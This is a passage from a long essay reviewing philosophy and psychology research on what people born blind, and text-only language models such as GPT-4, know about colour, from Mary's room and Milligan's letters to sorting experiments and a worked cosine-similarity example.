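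Most philosophers agree that Mary gains something, but disagree about what it is. According to the ability reply, she learns no new fact but learns how to imagine, remember and recognise red, as someone might learn to ride a bicycle after reading every book on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Qualia* gives an objection using the example of Marianna, who leaves her colourless surroundings but at first sees only objects with arbitrary colours. She can now imagine and remember colours and sort things by them, but nobody has told her which one is the colour of the sky, so she still doesn't know what seeing the sky is like for other people. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that the reply gets the order wrong, since you need to know what red is like to acquire these abilities.

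Another reply is that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, although these are the same fact, because Twain was Clemens. Similarly, Mary already knew all about the brain state people are in when they see red. Once she sees red herself, she can also think of that state from the inside, as *this* experience.

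Depending on the reply, the blind physicist lacks a fact, some abilities or a way of thinking. It is less clear that the lack would affect her reasoning. Chalmers asks whether Mary could answer any questions after seeing the tomato that she couldn't answer before. A few questions about colour might become easier if she reasons as ordinary people do. But he suspects that an ideal reasoner could already have worked out every answer in her room, and that the experience might at best make her faster. He uses this to argue that senses need not help a language model answer questions in text, as long as the text contains the same information. This is a lot to assume, because nobody has written down everything there is to see, and neither people nor models reason ideally.

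Mary is also a poor substitute for someone blind from birth, because her eyes work and she has seen light, shadow and many shades of grey. A text-only model is even less like her. We can imagine what Mary gains when she leaves the room because we assume she was conscious all along.

Chalmers raises a related puzzle about models with image input, which receive a photograph as a list of numbers. Somebody could type the same list into a text-only model, and a powerful enough one might process it almost as well as a multimodal model does. If the multimodal model had a full concept of red, it would be odd for the text-only model to lack one merely because its numbers arrived as text. Perhaps neither model has the concept, or perhaps the multimodal model uses images differently enough that only it has the concept. Chalmers tentatively favours the view that a text-only model could have sensory concepts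 too.

### What Milligan said that he was missing

Locke gives his blind man only one line, as the punchline of an anecdote. Martin Milligan, who taught philosophy at Leeds and had been blind for as long as he could remember, discussed blindness at length in letters with the philosopher and broadcaster Bryan Magee. Oxford University Press published their correspondence as *On Blindness* in 1995, after Milligan's death.

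Magee hoped that a person with one sense fewer might help sighted people to imagine having one more. The philosopher Ian Hacking's review of the letters, *On Blindness*, in the London Review of Books, describes how Milligan kept turning Magee's questions about experience into questions about what people can do. When Magee asked what in his experience made him aware that he lacked a sense, Milligan replied that some people could drive buses for hours through busy traffic without bumping into things, and he couldn't. Winder's *Darkness visible* (1995) adds that Milligan preferred to ask why it was reasonable for him to *believe* that he was blind, because he had no experience of sight to compare with his own and had to take other people's word for it.

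Magee argued that many descriptions have visual content that comes only from seeing. A blind person can learn when people use a colour word and how it connects with other words, but Magee considered this meaning of a "behaviourist, black-box type". Many critics would now say the same of a language model. Magee also thought that if everybody were blind, nobody could have the concept of sight. Milligan replied that we understand plenty of things we never experience, such as millions of years and the particles of theoretical physics. He thought a clever race of blind people could work out from their other concepts what it would be to detect distant objects using light.

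Milligan readily admitted that he couldn't tell the colour of a man's tie at a glance or see a person blush, although he might notice from a sigh or a change of voice that somebody had turned pale. When Magee described how moved he had been by great flocks of pink flamingos taking off from a lake in Kenya, Milligan agreed that blind people must miss some emotions. But he denied that he lacked any concepts, and he challenged Magee to say what was missing. He argued that something nobody could put into words couldn't affect whether an inference was valid, so it wasn't part of a concept. He granted that words differ from concepts in this respect, because they can call up visual images that a blind person won't have.

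His argument about inference is good, though it depends on a narrow idea of concepts. Suppose a decorator looks at a wall and a cushion and thinks, "The wall is that shade, and so is the cushion, so they match." She may have no name for the shade. If she tells Milligan that both have it, he can draw the same conclusion just as validly, but he can't find out for himself that the wall and the cushion have the same colour. Anyone who thinks that having a concept includes being able to recognise examples of it will say that he lacks part of this one, but that lack is not a failure of reasoning.

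Milligan also used an argument from Wittgenstein, which Jane O'Grady explains in Times Higher Education. If each of us learned words by naming private experiences, we could never be confident that we understood one another, so the private experience must be irrelevant to the shared meaning. Rolfe, who studied under Milligan, reports in *The Question* that Milligan went further and held that all knowledge, including so-called experiential knowledge, is knowledge that something is true. Magee thought this preposterous. Most people would probably agree with Magee, since knowing the taste of coffee doesn't seem to be only a matter of knowing true sentences about it.

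If meaning is entirely public, a text-only model that used colour words correctly enough would have as good a claim to understand them as Milligan had. But Milligan relied on private experience more than his theory required. O'Grady describes him appreciating the "brownness" of coffee through its taste, and comparing the effects of different frequencies of light with sounds that clash or harmonise. A text-only model can reproduce these comparisons without ever having tasted coffee or heard a chord.

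### The blind man whom philosophers imagine

In *Locke and Hume’s Philosophical Theory of Color is Investigated*, Hayhoe, Cohen and Garcia Carrizosa criticise the way philosophers have used blindness. Simon Hayhoe writes of a "cult of the man born completely blind". Philosophers use this figure, who is always male and has never had any visual experience, to show what people can't know without sight. Most blind people, however, have some sight or once had it.

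The best-known example is a question that the Irish scientist William Molyneux put to Locke in 1688. If a man blind from birth had learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch and then gained his sight, could he tell which was which by looking, before touching them? *Molyneux's question and interpersonal variations in multimodal mental imagery among blind subjects* argues that the answer will be yes for some blind people and no for others, because they differ in whether they have visual imagery.

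The criticism needs some care, since philosophers did not always ignore real blind people. Hayhoe and colleagues quote Locke's report of a conversation with a man blinded by smallpox as a small child. The Public Domain Review's *Seeking Enlightenment* is about Denis Diderot's 1749 *Letter on the Blind*. Diderot wrote about Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. Hume denied that people born blind have ideas of colour, but he did not doubt their intelligence. In a 1762 letter, he wrote that they have very complete ideas of space and that some have been great geometers.

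Even so, the theory may have done harm. Hayhoe and colleagues say it helped to justify what early schools for the blind taught, partly through Hume's influence on Thomas Blacklock, a blind writer who proposed such schools. As late as 1950, the psychologist Géza Révész wrote that nobody born blind could become aware of the diversity of nature.

To test the theory, Hayhoe and colleagues studied Armagan, who had never had sight, according to medical tests at Harvard. The researchers emailed twelve questions to his manager, who put them to him in Turkish and translated his answers. They also drew on earlier research about his drawing. Armagan plans each painting in his head, including the colours, and relies on memory and on what sighted people have told him. The researchers conclude that he can use his knowledge of colour creatively, and that this challenges Locke and Hume.

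It does challenge Révész, and any school that didn't give its blind pupils paint. It is less of a problem for Locke, who claimed that a blind person couldn't have the sensation of scarlet in mind, which is compatible with learning where to put scarlet on a canvas. The two sides mean different things by "understanding colour". The parity argument also relies on an imagined blind person, and only experiments with real blind people can show how much such a person would know.

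### The view that meaning is conscious experience

Some philosophers think the question is whether a system is conscious of what words mean, regardless of how many senses it has. Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, argues that meaning is "nothing but qualia", the felt qualities that make up what it is like to have an experience. On his view, understanding a sentence is a kind of experience, so a system that has no experiences understands nothing.

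Like Searle, Masi doesn't think that cameras or a robot body would help, because they would only give the machine more symbols. But he also doesn't think that every meaning comes from the senses. We can't see or touch justice, but thinking about it has a felt quality of its own. He could therefore accept Chalmers's pure thinkers, whom Chalmers imagines as conscious of their own thoughts. In his view, they could mean something by "two" without having any senses, because meaning depends on consciousness. For the same reason, a robot with excellent eyesight couldn't mean anything by "red" if it weren't conscious.

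A more careful argument for this kind of view comes from an older dispute. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because you never see one without the other. Quine thought that nothing in the stranger's behaviour could settle which it meant, and concluded that there was no fact to settle. Searle replied that in his own case he knew perfectly well which he meant. If he's right, something other than behaviour gives his words their exact meaning, and his conscious point of view is an obvious candidate. A machine without a conscious point of view would then have nothing to give its words an exact meaning, however well it talked.

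Masi accepts that people blind from birth understand talk about colour. He even says that their words get connected to colours much as a language model's do, through what sighted people tell them. But he thinks that their other experiences, such as sounds and smells, help them make sense of what they hear. He takes consciousness to be the relevant difference that the parity argument allows for, so on his view the blind physicist's case can't show that a machine without any experience understands anything.

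This conclusion follows if the view is right, but the view is hard to establish. Saying that consciousness fixes the meaning of "rabbit" doesn't explain how, since a mental picture of a rabbit is equally a picture of its undetached parts. Masi also supports his view with language models' mistakes, such as saying that four American states begin with K and listing Kansas and Kentucky twice. Such mistakes are weak evidence now that models have solved open problems in mathematics. They were never very good evidence about consciousness, because conscious people make silly mistakes too.

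### Intelligence without consciousness

The usual reply is that intelligence can exist without consciousness. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be a system, from access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning and for controlling action. It holds that abilities such as finding one's way or working out what others believe can in principle exist without consciousness. If so, a machine could have the broad abilities that make up general intelligence without any experience of using them.

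Experiments on language models bear more directly on whether information is available for reasoning and report (access consciousness) than on whether there is subjective experience (phenomenal consciousness). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that its results are arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness, but draws no conclusion from them about phenomenal consciousness.

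Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts, because they belong to a language that already exists. A printed "Wet paint" notice means that the paint is wet, although the notice understands nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if Grindrod is right, this doesn't justify crediting models with mental properties. This objection limits what Grindrod's argument can show about understanding, but it leaves open whether the model can solve the problems it writes about.

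Masi can respond that such a machine wouldn't be *generally* intelligent, because he defines general intelligence as reasoning that rests on genuine comprehension, and he takes comprehension to be conscious. Someone who defines general intelligence by what a system can do will accept that an unconscious machine might lack comprehension in his sense and still call it generally intelligent. They disagree about abilities only if Masi predicts that a machine without experience will never be able to do some task, and he would then need to say which one.

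Blindsight is some evidence that people can have an ability without the experience that usually comes with it. After damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they often guess correctly what is there when asked. This ability is much more limited than normal sight. Masi replies that these people may have been conscious of what was there in a way they couldn't report. That is possible, but if experience can be present when a person sincerely denies it, we can't be sure that a machine has none just because nothing it says convinces us.

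## What people born blind know about colour

Psychologists have tested blind people's knowledge of colour since at least the 1970s, and have found that blind people do much better on some kinds of knowledge than on others. Someone can know that orange is close to red without knowing that foxes are orange, or know what colour foxes are without being able to explain why most foxes are the same colour while cars vary.

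### Which colours are alike

Colour similarity space is the arrangement of colours by how alike people judge them to be. To map it, researchers read out pairs of colour names and ask how similar the two colours are. A statistical technique, multidimensional scaling, then places each colour as a point so that the distances between points fit the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose somebody rates red and orange one unit apart, orange and yellow one unit apart, and red and yellow two units apart. The only arrangement that fits is a straight line with orange in the middle. Adding green, blue and purple bends the line into a ring, known as the colour wheel, because people judge purple to be close to both blue and red.

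Gloria Marmor (1978) used ratings of this kind to ask whether the age at which people went blind affected their grasp of colour names. People blind from early in life still knew, for instance, that orange is more like yellow than like green. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) compared sighted, colour-blind and totally blind people. In an experiment by Armin Saysani and colleagues (2018), described in Ostarek and Bottini's review, the ratings of congenitally blind people again produced the typical colour wheel.

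Blind people can't have worked out from physics that purple is close to red. Judged by wavelength alone, violet and red are the least alike of all colours, but they are near neighbours on the colour wheel. Anyone who puts purple next to red has learned something about how colours look to other people, or at least about how other people mix paint.

A person can also learn the wheel from very few facts. Six colours make fifteen pairs, but someone who knows only the six neighbouring pairs can estimate the other nine by counting steps around the ring. A good score on this task may therefore rest on a few remarks heard in childhood, though it does show that the person can use those remarks to answer new questions and not just recite them.

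Colour-blind people arrange colour words along three axes, red to green, blue to yellow and dark to light, much as other people do, according to earlier research summarised in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021). When they arrange coloured patches instead, the red-to-green axis collapses. They have learned from other people about a contrast they can't see well.

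Jonauskaite and colleagues then tested whether colour-blind people also link colours with the usual emotions. They asked 64 red-green colour-blind men and 66 other men to match twelve colours with twenty emotions. Some men saw the colours' names and others saw patches. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Answers for names and patches matched slightly better among the men with normal colour vision, so seeing the colours may contribute a little. There is less evidence about people who have never seen colour. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which twelve congenitally blind people rated colours on many emotional scales much as sighted people do, but varied a great deal among themselves.

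### Kelli, and what blind children hear

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. Words like "look" and "green" had meaning for her, which many people would not have expected. To Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands. When somebody told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces upwards. When told she could touch a table but not look at it, she just tapped it, and when told she could now look at it, she felt it all over.

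Kelli treated colour differently. By the age of four she understood that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that people can detect colours only with their eyes. She also knew the colours of some things, for example that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. One child can't show what blind children usually know, but Kelli's case shows that a blind child can learn, before starting school, what sort of property colour is and that she can't perceive it herself.

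Elika Bergelson's research group has since studied larger numbers of blind children. In *The Role of Vision in the Acquisition of Words*, Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared parents' reports of the words that 40 congenitally blind children could say with reports on more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation. But they said much the same kinds of words, with a similar balance between words linked to sight and words linked to the other senses.

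Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked at whether parents of blind children make up for the missing sense by talking differently. They put small recorders on 15 blind children and 15 sighted ones, mostly one- and two-year-olds, and recorded whole days of speech at home. The blind children heard about as many words, about as much conversation and just as much talk about purely visual things. The one clear difference was that they heard slightly more about the past, the future and hypothetical events. So blind children seem to learn from much the same language as sighted children, though they must learn less from some of it, because a blind child who hears "Look at the red bus" can't see what red looks like.

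### The colours of fruit and animals

Someone can know how colours relate to each other without knowing what colour a lime is. Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) tested whether blind people knew the colours of fruit and vegetables, and all but a few named them accurately. The researchers also asked blind and sighted participants which items were most alike, without mentioning colour. The two groups' judgements of everyday objects correlated at more than 0.88, but colour affected blind participants' judgements of fruit and vegetables less than sighted participants', even among those who had named the colours correctly. For example, they knew that bananas and lemons are both yellow, but this didn't make the two seem more alike to them.

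Animals are harder. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults, plus 35 sighted people online for comparison. Participants in the two main groups sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two animals in the same pile, then compared the groups.

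They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. If eight people out of ten call an animal white and two call it grey, that chance is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 0.64.

| Feature | Correlation between the two groups | Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | Ease of putting into words |
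|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, which is by far the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white (polar bear, sheep, swan) and pink (pig, flamingo). The blind participants' piles showed no such groups, and they didn't agree much with each other either. This suggests that blind people don't learn about animals mainly by remembering what sighted people say they look like, since they would then have done best on the features that are easiest to describe.

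But their mistakes seemed to follow from what they knew about kinds of animals. About half of them said that a hippopotamus has fur, and 30 per cent said the same of an elephant. This is a sensible guess, since most mammals have fur. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, since the other two are tall with long necks. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. 55 per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so knowing that a shark is a fish was more useful for this question than knowing what it looks like.

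### Why things have the colours they do

*Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), a later paper by Judy Kim and colleagues, makes blind people's knowledge of colour look better than the animal study does, because it covered principles as well as facts. The British Psychological Society reports that 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted people took part in three experiments, which used 54 real objects. Some were natural, such as strawberries. Others were artificial, and either had a colour that serves a purpose, such as stop signs, or could be any colour, such as cars.

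When participants named a common colour for each object, the blind group agreed with one another much less than the sighted group did. But when asked to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two randomly picked examples of an object were to be the same colour, both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs probably would be and two cars probably wouldn't. As a check, the participants also judged whether two people would use an object for the same purpose. Both groups expected people to use cars in the same way, but not natural things.

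The blind participants might simply have heard a lot about lemons and cars, so the researchers repeated the questions with invented objects, which nobody could have heard described. The two groups' answers again followed the same pattern. Blind people had been somewhat less sure than sighted people that two examples of a real natural object would match, but this difference disappeared with invented ones. That makes sense if both groups share the principle and differ only in how many particular cases they know.

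The participants also explained in their own words why things have the colours they have. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that blind people's explanations were as deep as sighted people's. For example, all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few of the blind participants said that the bears are black to absorb heat and keep warm. The wrong answer with that reason is better evidence that somebody can think than the right answer alone.

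### Word patterns or reasoning

All the researchers involved agree that blind people learn about colour mostly through language, but they disagree about how. This disagreement led to an exchange of letters in 2019 in the journal that had published the animal study.

Kim and colleagues had argued that blind children learn about appearance from language indirectly. People tell a blind child that an ostrich is a bird and that birds have feathers, and the child infers that ostriches have feathers. This would explain why blind people did worst on colour, because knowing that something is a bird tells you a lot about its shape and covering but almost nothing about its colour.

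Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that people might learn much of this from the patterns in which words occur, without any reasoning. They used programs from the same family as Word2Vec, which turn words into lists of numbers. To decide whether a shark has skin or feathers, they checked whether the numbers for "shark" were closer to those for "skin" or for "feathers". The similarities between the animals' numbers correlated with people's judgements about shape, texture and colour. Like the blind participants' answers, the numbers reflected much less about colour than about shape. Word patterns also contained a good deal of information about which animals are related, so they might be the source of the knowledge on which the reasoning proposed by Kim and colleagues depends.

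Kim and colleagues answered in *Reply to Lewis et al* that, on every feature they examined, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the program. The program also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. A blind person who says that elephants have fur has applied a good rule to an exception, but it is hard to think of any rule that would lead to the goldfish mistake.

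The other challenge came from Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. They doubted that people talk about the usual colours of animals. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, they counted how often each animal appeared with each colour. For 23 of the 30 animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the typical colour. People don't usually mention what everybody can see. So blind people might rely on descriptions after all and do badly on colour because the descriptions mislead them.

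But the blind participants didn't make the mistakes that such descriptions would cause. In *Reply to Ostarek et al*, Kim and colleagues pointed out that when blind people named the colours of their piles, they still gave an animal's typical colour more often than an untypical one, so they were not repeating whichever colour they had heard most. A listener who knows that people tend to mention what is unusual can learn from "look, a white crow" that crows are not normally white, whereas a program that only counts words would link crows with white.

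The polar bear shows how the accounts differ. If a blind woman learns only from word patterns, she has heard "polar bear" near "ice", "seal", "snow" and perhaps "white", and she answers "white" if it turns up more often than other colours. She can't give a reason, and she might have said "brown" if people had talked more about a brown bear in a cartoon. If she instead reasons from what kind of thing a polar bear is, her answer depends on which fact she thinks of first. She might start with the fact that it is a mammal, so it has fur. It lives somewhere extremely cold, and dark things absorb more heat from the sun, so its fur is probably black. Or she might start with hunting, and reason that a bear needs to creep up on seals and that snow is white, so the bear is white too.

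The answer "black", and the reason given for it, are therefore better explained by reasoning than by word patterns. This evidence isn't conclusive, because polar bears do have black skin under their fur, and some participants may have remembered hearing this. The invented objects are better evidence, since participants had no facts about them to remember. However, people born blind can't work out by reasoning that flamingos are pink, and have to learn it from others.

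Ostarek and colleagues also made a point that seems right whatever one thinks of their use of subtitles. To reason from the fact that an ostrich is a bird, you must first have learned that it is one, and a blind person probably learned it from what people said. They concluded that learning from descriptions and learning by inference are so intertwined that neither comes first. Kim and colleagues suggested that programs would learn more about appearance from text if they too made inferences, explicitly or implicitly. The programs in this dispute were small and simple by present standards. Their failures show some limits of counting neighbouring words, but other systems trained on text may not share those limits.

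The same programs did better with verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle". Lewis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar these verbs are, and the programs' similarities correlated with those judgements at 0.63 and 0.59. Yet blindness may alter the meaning of words that have no obvious connection to sight. In *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, Bao and Hasson (2024) took a list of 300 numbers for each word and searched for the ones that best predicted each group's judgements. For verbs about light, nearly the same numbers worked for both groups. The numbers that mattered for verbs of seeing also overlapped a fair amount with those that mattered for verbs like "learn" and "discover" in sighted people, but almost not at all in blind people. Perhaps sighted people think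 of discovering something as partly seeing it.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

A blind person and a sighted person who both say that strawberries are red might be relying on quite different things. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Xiaoying Wang and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of blind and sighted people who were thinking about the typical colours of fruit and vegetables. They looked for areas where things of similar colour, such as strawberries and cherries, produced similar patterns of activity. In both groups, this happened towards the front of the temporal lobe, which lies behind the temple. It also happened in V4, a part of the visual cortex that processes colour, but only in sighted people.

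Roberto Bottini and colleagues (2020) found a similar result with colour words. Their participants judged how alike two colours were, and the scans showed where the brain's response depended on that similarity. In sighted people it was near V4, and in blind people it was in a part of the temporal lobe associated with language. Banks and colleagues take findings like these to mean that everyone has an abstract form of colour knowledge and that sighted people also have a sensory form.

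Ostarek and Bottini use the scans to test the idea behind Locke's story of the man who compared scarlet to a trumpet, which is that each blind person may understand colours by privately matching them to sounds or textures. If so, colour words should engage the parts of the brain that deal with those senses. The activity instead appeared in areas that researchers associate with language and abstract meaning. This counts against private matching as the main explanation, although individuals could differ in ways that don't show up in group averages.

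Scans show that a brain region is active, but not whether a person needs it to know something. Brain damage provides a more direct test, and Ostarek and Bottini mention patients who could no longer perceive colour properly but still knew what colours things were. These patients seem to have lost the sensory form of colour knowledge and kept the abstract one. But people say "grass" and "green" together so often that a patient might answer from word association alone, and some patients fail tests that can't be answered this way.

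If the interpretation is right, sighted people have the same kind of colour knowledge as blind people, along with another kind. Supporters of the parity argument could welcome this, because it suggests that language can supply much of what anyone knows about colour. A critic can reply that the people in these studies who have this abstract knowledge have also touched and tasted things such as strawberries.

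### What touch can replace

A blind person can learn many visual facts in other ways, such as by feeling that a cup is round. The 2025 research examines how much touch makes up for the lack of sight.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. The things included animals, musical instruments, food, fabrics and strong-smelling substances. Blind people gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 against 2.74 for sighted people. Animals were the exception, probably because only two of the twenty were common pets and few people have touched animals such as alligators.

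The ratings for sight were 4.09 from blind people and 4.36 from sighted people, which is not a statistically significant difference. Speed and colleagues asked how *people* experience each thing, because they expected blind participants to answer 0 every time if asked about themselves. The answers therefore show that blind people know how much sighted people rely on sight, but not that sight plays the same part in a blind person's own idea of an avocado. The item-by-item correlation between the two groups' ratings was also lower for sight, at 0.55, than for any other sense. For smell it was 0.94. Blind people rated satin as more visual than sighted people did and perfume as less visual, perhaps because they don't see the bottles. Five of the 17 blind participants had lost their sight after birth, one of them at the age of five, so a few may have had some visual memories.

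Léo Dutriaux and Bottini tested whether blind people draw on touch when they remember phrases about seeing. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025), 25 people blind from birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar", "to see a guitar" and "to hear a guitar". They sat with their hands either resting on a table or behind their backs. Earlier work had shown that people remember phrases about handling things less well when their hands are behind them, presumably because the action is harder to imagine. If blind people "see" with their hands, as Kelli did, this posture should also harm their memory for phrases about seeing.

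Contrary to the prediction, blind participants remembered the seeing phrases better with their hands behind their backs. The posture made no reliable difference to sighted people's memory for them. The result suggests that seeing and the hands are connected in some way for blind people. But since it contradicts the prediction, it doesn't support any particular account of the connection, and somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on it.

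*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports a study in which blind and sighted people described things with silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. They also listed fewer facts about what animals look, sound or feel like. The two groups differed most on animals, as they did in Kim and colleagues' sorting task.

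Touch can therefore explain much of what blind people know about shape and texture, but not what they know about colour. A person born blind can feel that a ripe banana is softer than an unripe one, but someone has to tell them that it is also yellower.

### What survives without sight, and for whom

People born blind know best how colour works: which colours are alike, that lemons are all much the same colour while cars can differ, and that a stop sign has its colour for a reason. They can work out much of this from a few general facts picked up in ordinary conversation. Their knowledge of the colours of particular things is patchier, because each one is a separate fact. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people share more knowledge about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and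 of objects like stop signs than about the colours of things whose colour serves no purpose.

Blind people are probably also more likely to know a colour if it is useful to know. Ostarek and Bottini point out that a fruit's colour helps you decide whether to eat it, since a green banana isn't ripe and a black one may be rotten, while very little depends on the colour of a rhinoceros. They suggest that blind people may do worse in some tests partly because they hear less about the less useful colours or care less about them. A blind zookeeper might well know more about the colours of animals than a sighted person with no interest in them. If that is the explanation, anybody could fill the gaps by asking.

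Individuals differ a lot. In the animal study, over 30 per cent of the blind participants gave answers about shape, texture and size that the researchers could not tell from those of sighted people, but none did so for colour. Yet some congenitally blind people in other experiments have known as much about colour as sighted people, while a few of Connolly and colleagues' participants did poorly even on the colours of fruit.

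In groups of about 20, an average may describe hardly anybody. The participants were also not typical of blind people. Kim and colleagues recruited those in the animal study at a National Federation of the Blind convention in Florida, and these participants averaged more than fifteen years of education. Blind people with less schooling, or fewer sighted people to talk to, may know less about colour than these experiments suggest.

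## What language models know about colour from text, and what images add

Blind people and language models can both learn about colour from the words of people who see it, so it makes sense to ask them the same questions. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to guess how many colours each of 60 objects has.

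The objects came in 30 pairs of the same shape, and only one object in each pair has a reason to have many colours. For example, a fairy-tale book is colourful to appeal to children, unlike an instruction manual, and fruit sweets have different colours for different flavours, unlike a mild painkiller. The researchers expected blind people to work out the answers from what each object is for. Blind people did give more colours to the objects with a reason to be colourful, by about as much as sighted people did. A separate group rated how much being colourful helps each object do its job, and these ratings correlated with blind people's answers at 0.82 and with sighted people's at 0.84.

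| Whose answers | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The first column averages the correlations of individual participants and the second compares whole groups, so figures are comparable down a column but not across a row. On all 60 objects, GPT-4's answers were as close to blind people's as to sighted people's, though people's answers were closer to each other.

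The pairs are a finer test because taking the difference between two objects removes whatever they share. If somebody gives the fairy-tale book nine colours and the manual three, the difference of six excludes any effect of both being books. On these differences, GPT-4 had statistically significant agreement with blind people but not with sighted people. These two results probably differ significantly from each other, which isn't always so when one is significant and the other isn't. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that have a variable in common, gives a probability of roughly 2 per cent for a gap this large arising by chance.

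Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness from language in partly different ways. The pairwise correlations also fit a simpler account, in which blind people and GPT-4 both rely on language and sighted people add memories of actual books and sweets. If GPT-4 resembled sighted people only in what blind people also know, its correlation with sighted people should be about 0.60 × 0.51, or 0.31, which is not far from the observed 0.23.

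People's explanations support the part of this account that concerns people. One sighted participant said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation also mentioned making the stories more engaging, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". GPT-4 has almost certainly never looked through a manual, so this wording seems to copy how people explain themselves, and it is poor evidence of how the model reached its number.

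### Remembering colours and working them out

Similar answers can come from reasoning or from a very large memory. A blind person can't remember the colour of everything, so a general rule about why things are colourful is very useful to her. A model can store many more separate facts. Hauptman and colleagues mention that only half of the blind participants in one earlier study called bananas yellow. GPT-4, by contrast, gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander.

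*Learning about color from language*, a 2025 study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, found that modern models usually name the colours sighted people would name. Some smaller models instead gave the colour that appears most often in text, even when it is unusual for the object, such as green for a banana. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake.

So a large model can get more colour facts right than a blind person and still be worse at explaining them. Testing models on invented objects would help to separate memory from reasoning, as it did in the research on blind people. Hauptman and colleagues used only familiar kinds of objects and left open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why things are colourful. GPT-4 did give one odd answer, in which scrapbooking tape had far more colours, relative to the other objects, than it did in people's answers.

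### How text can contain the colour wheel

Text can contain information about which colours look alike because people write about similar colours in similar ways. Suppose a program counts how often three colour words appear near three other words, with these invented results:

| | near "fire" | near "sunset" | near "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 9 |

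A common way to compare two rows is to multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For red and orange this gives (8×6 + 6×7 + 1×3) ÷ (√101 × √94), or about 0.95. Orange and blue score 0.45, and red and blue 0.25. The program can therefore calculate that red is more like orange than blue without any information about light.

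It has also made a mistake. On the colour wheel blue is closer to red, with purple between them, than to orange, which is on the opposite side. Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how well two such orderings match:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of comparisons

Three pairs of colours allow three comparisons. In both the text and eyesight rankings, red and orange are more alike than red and blue, and more alike than orange and blue. The rankings differ in the order of the other two pairs. With two agreements and one disagreement, τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Perfect agreement would give 1, and random orderings would average about 0.

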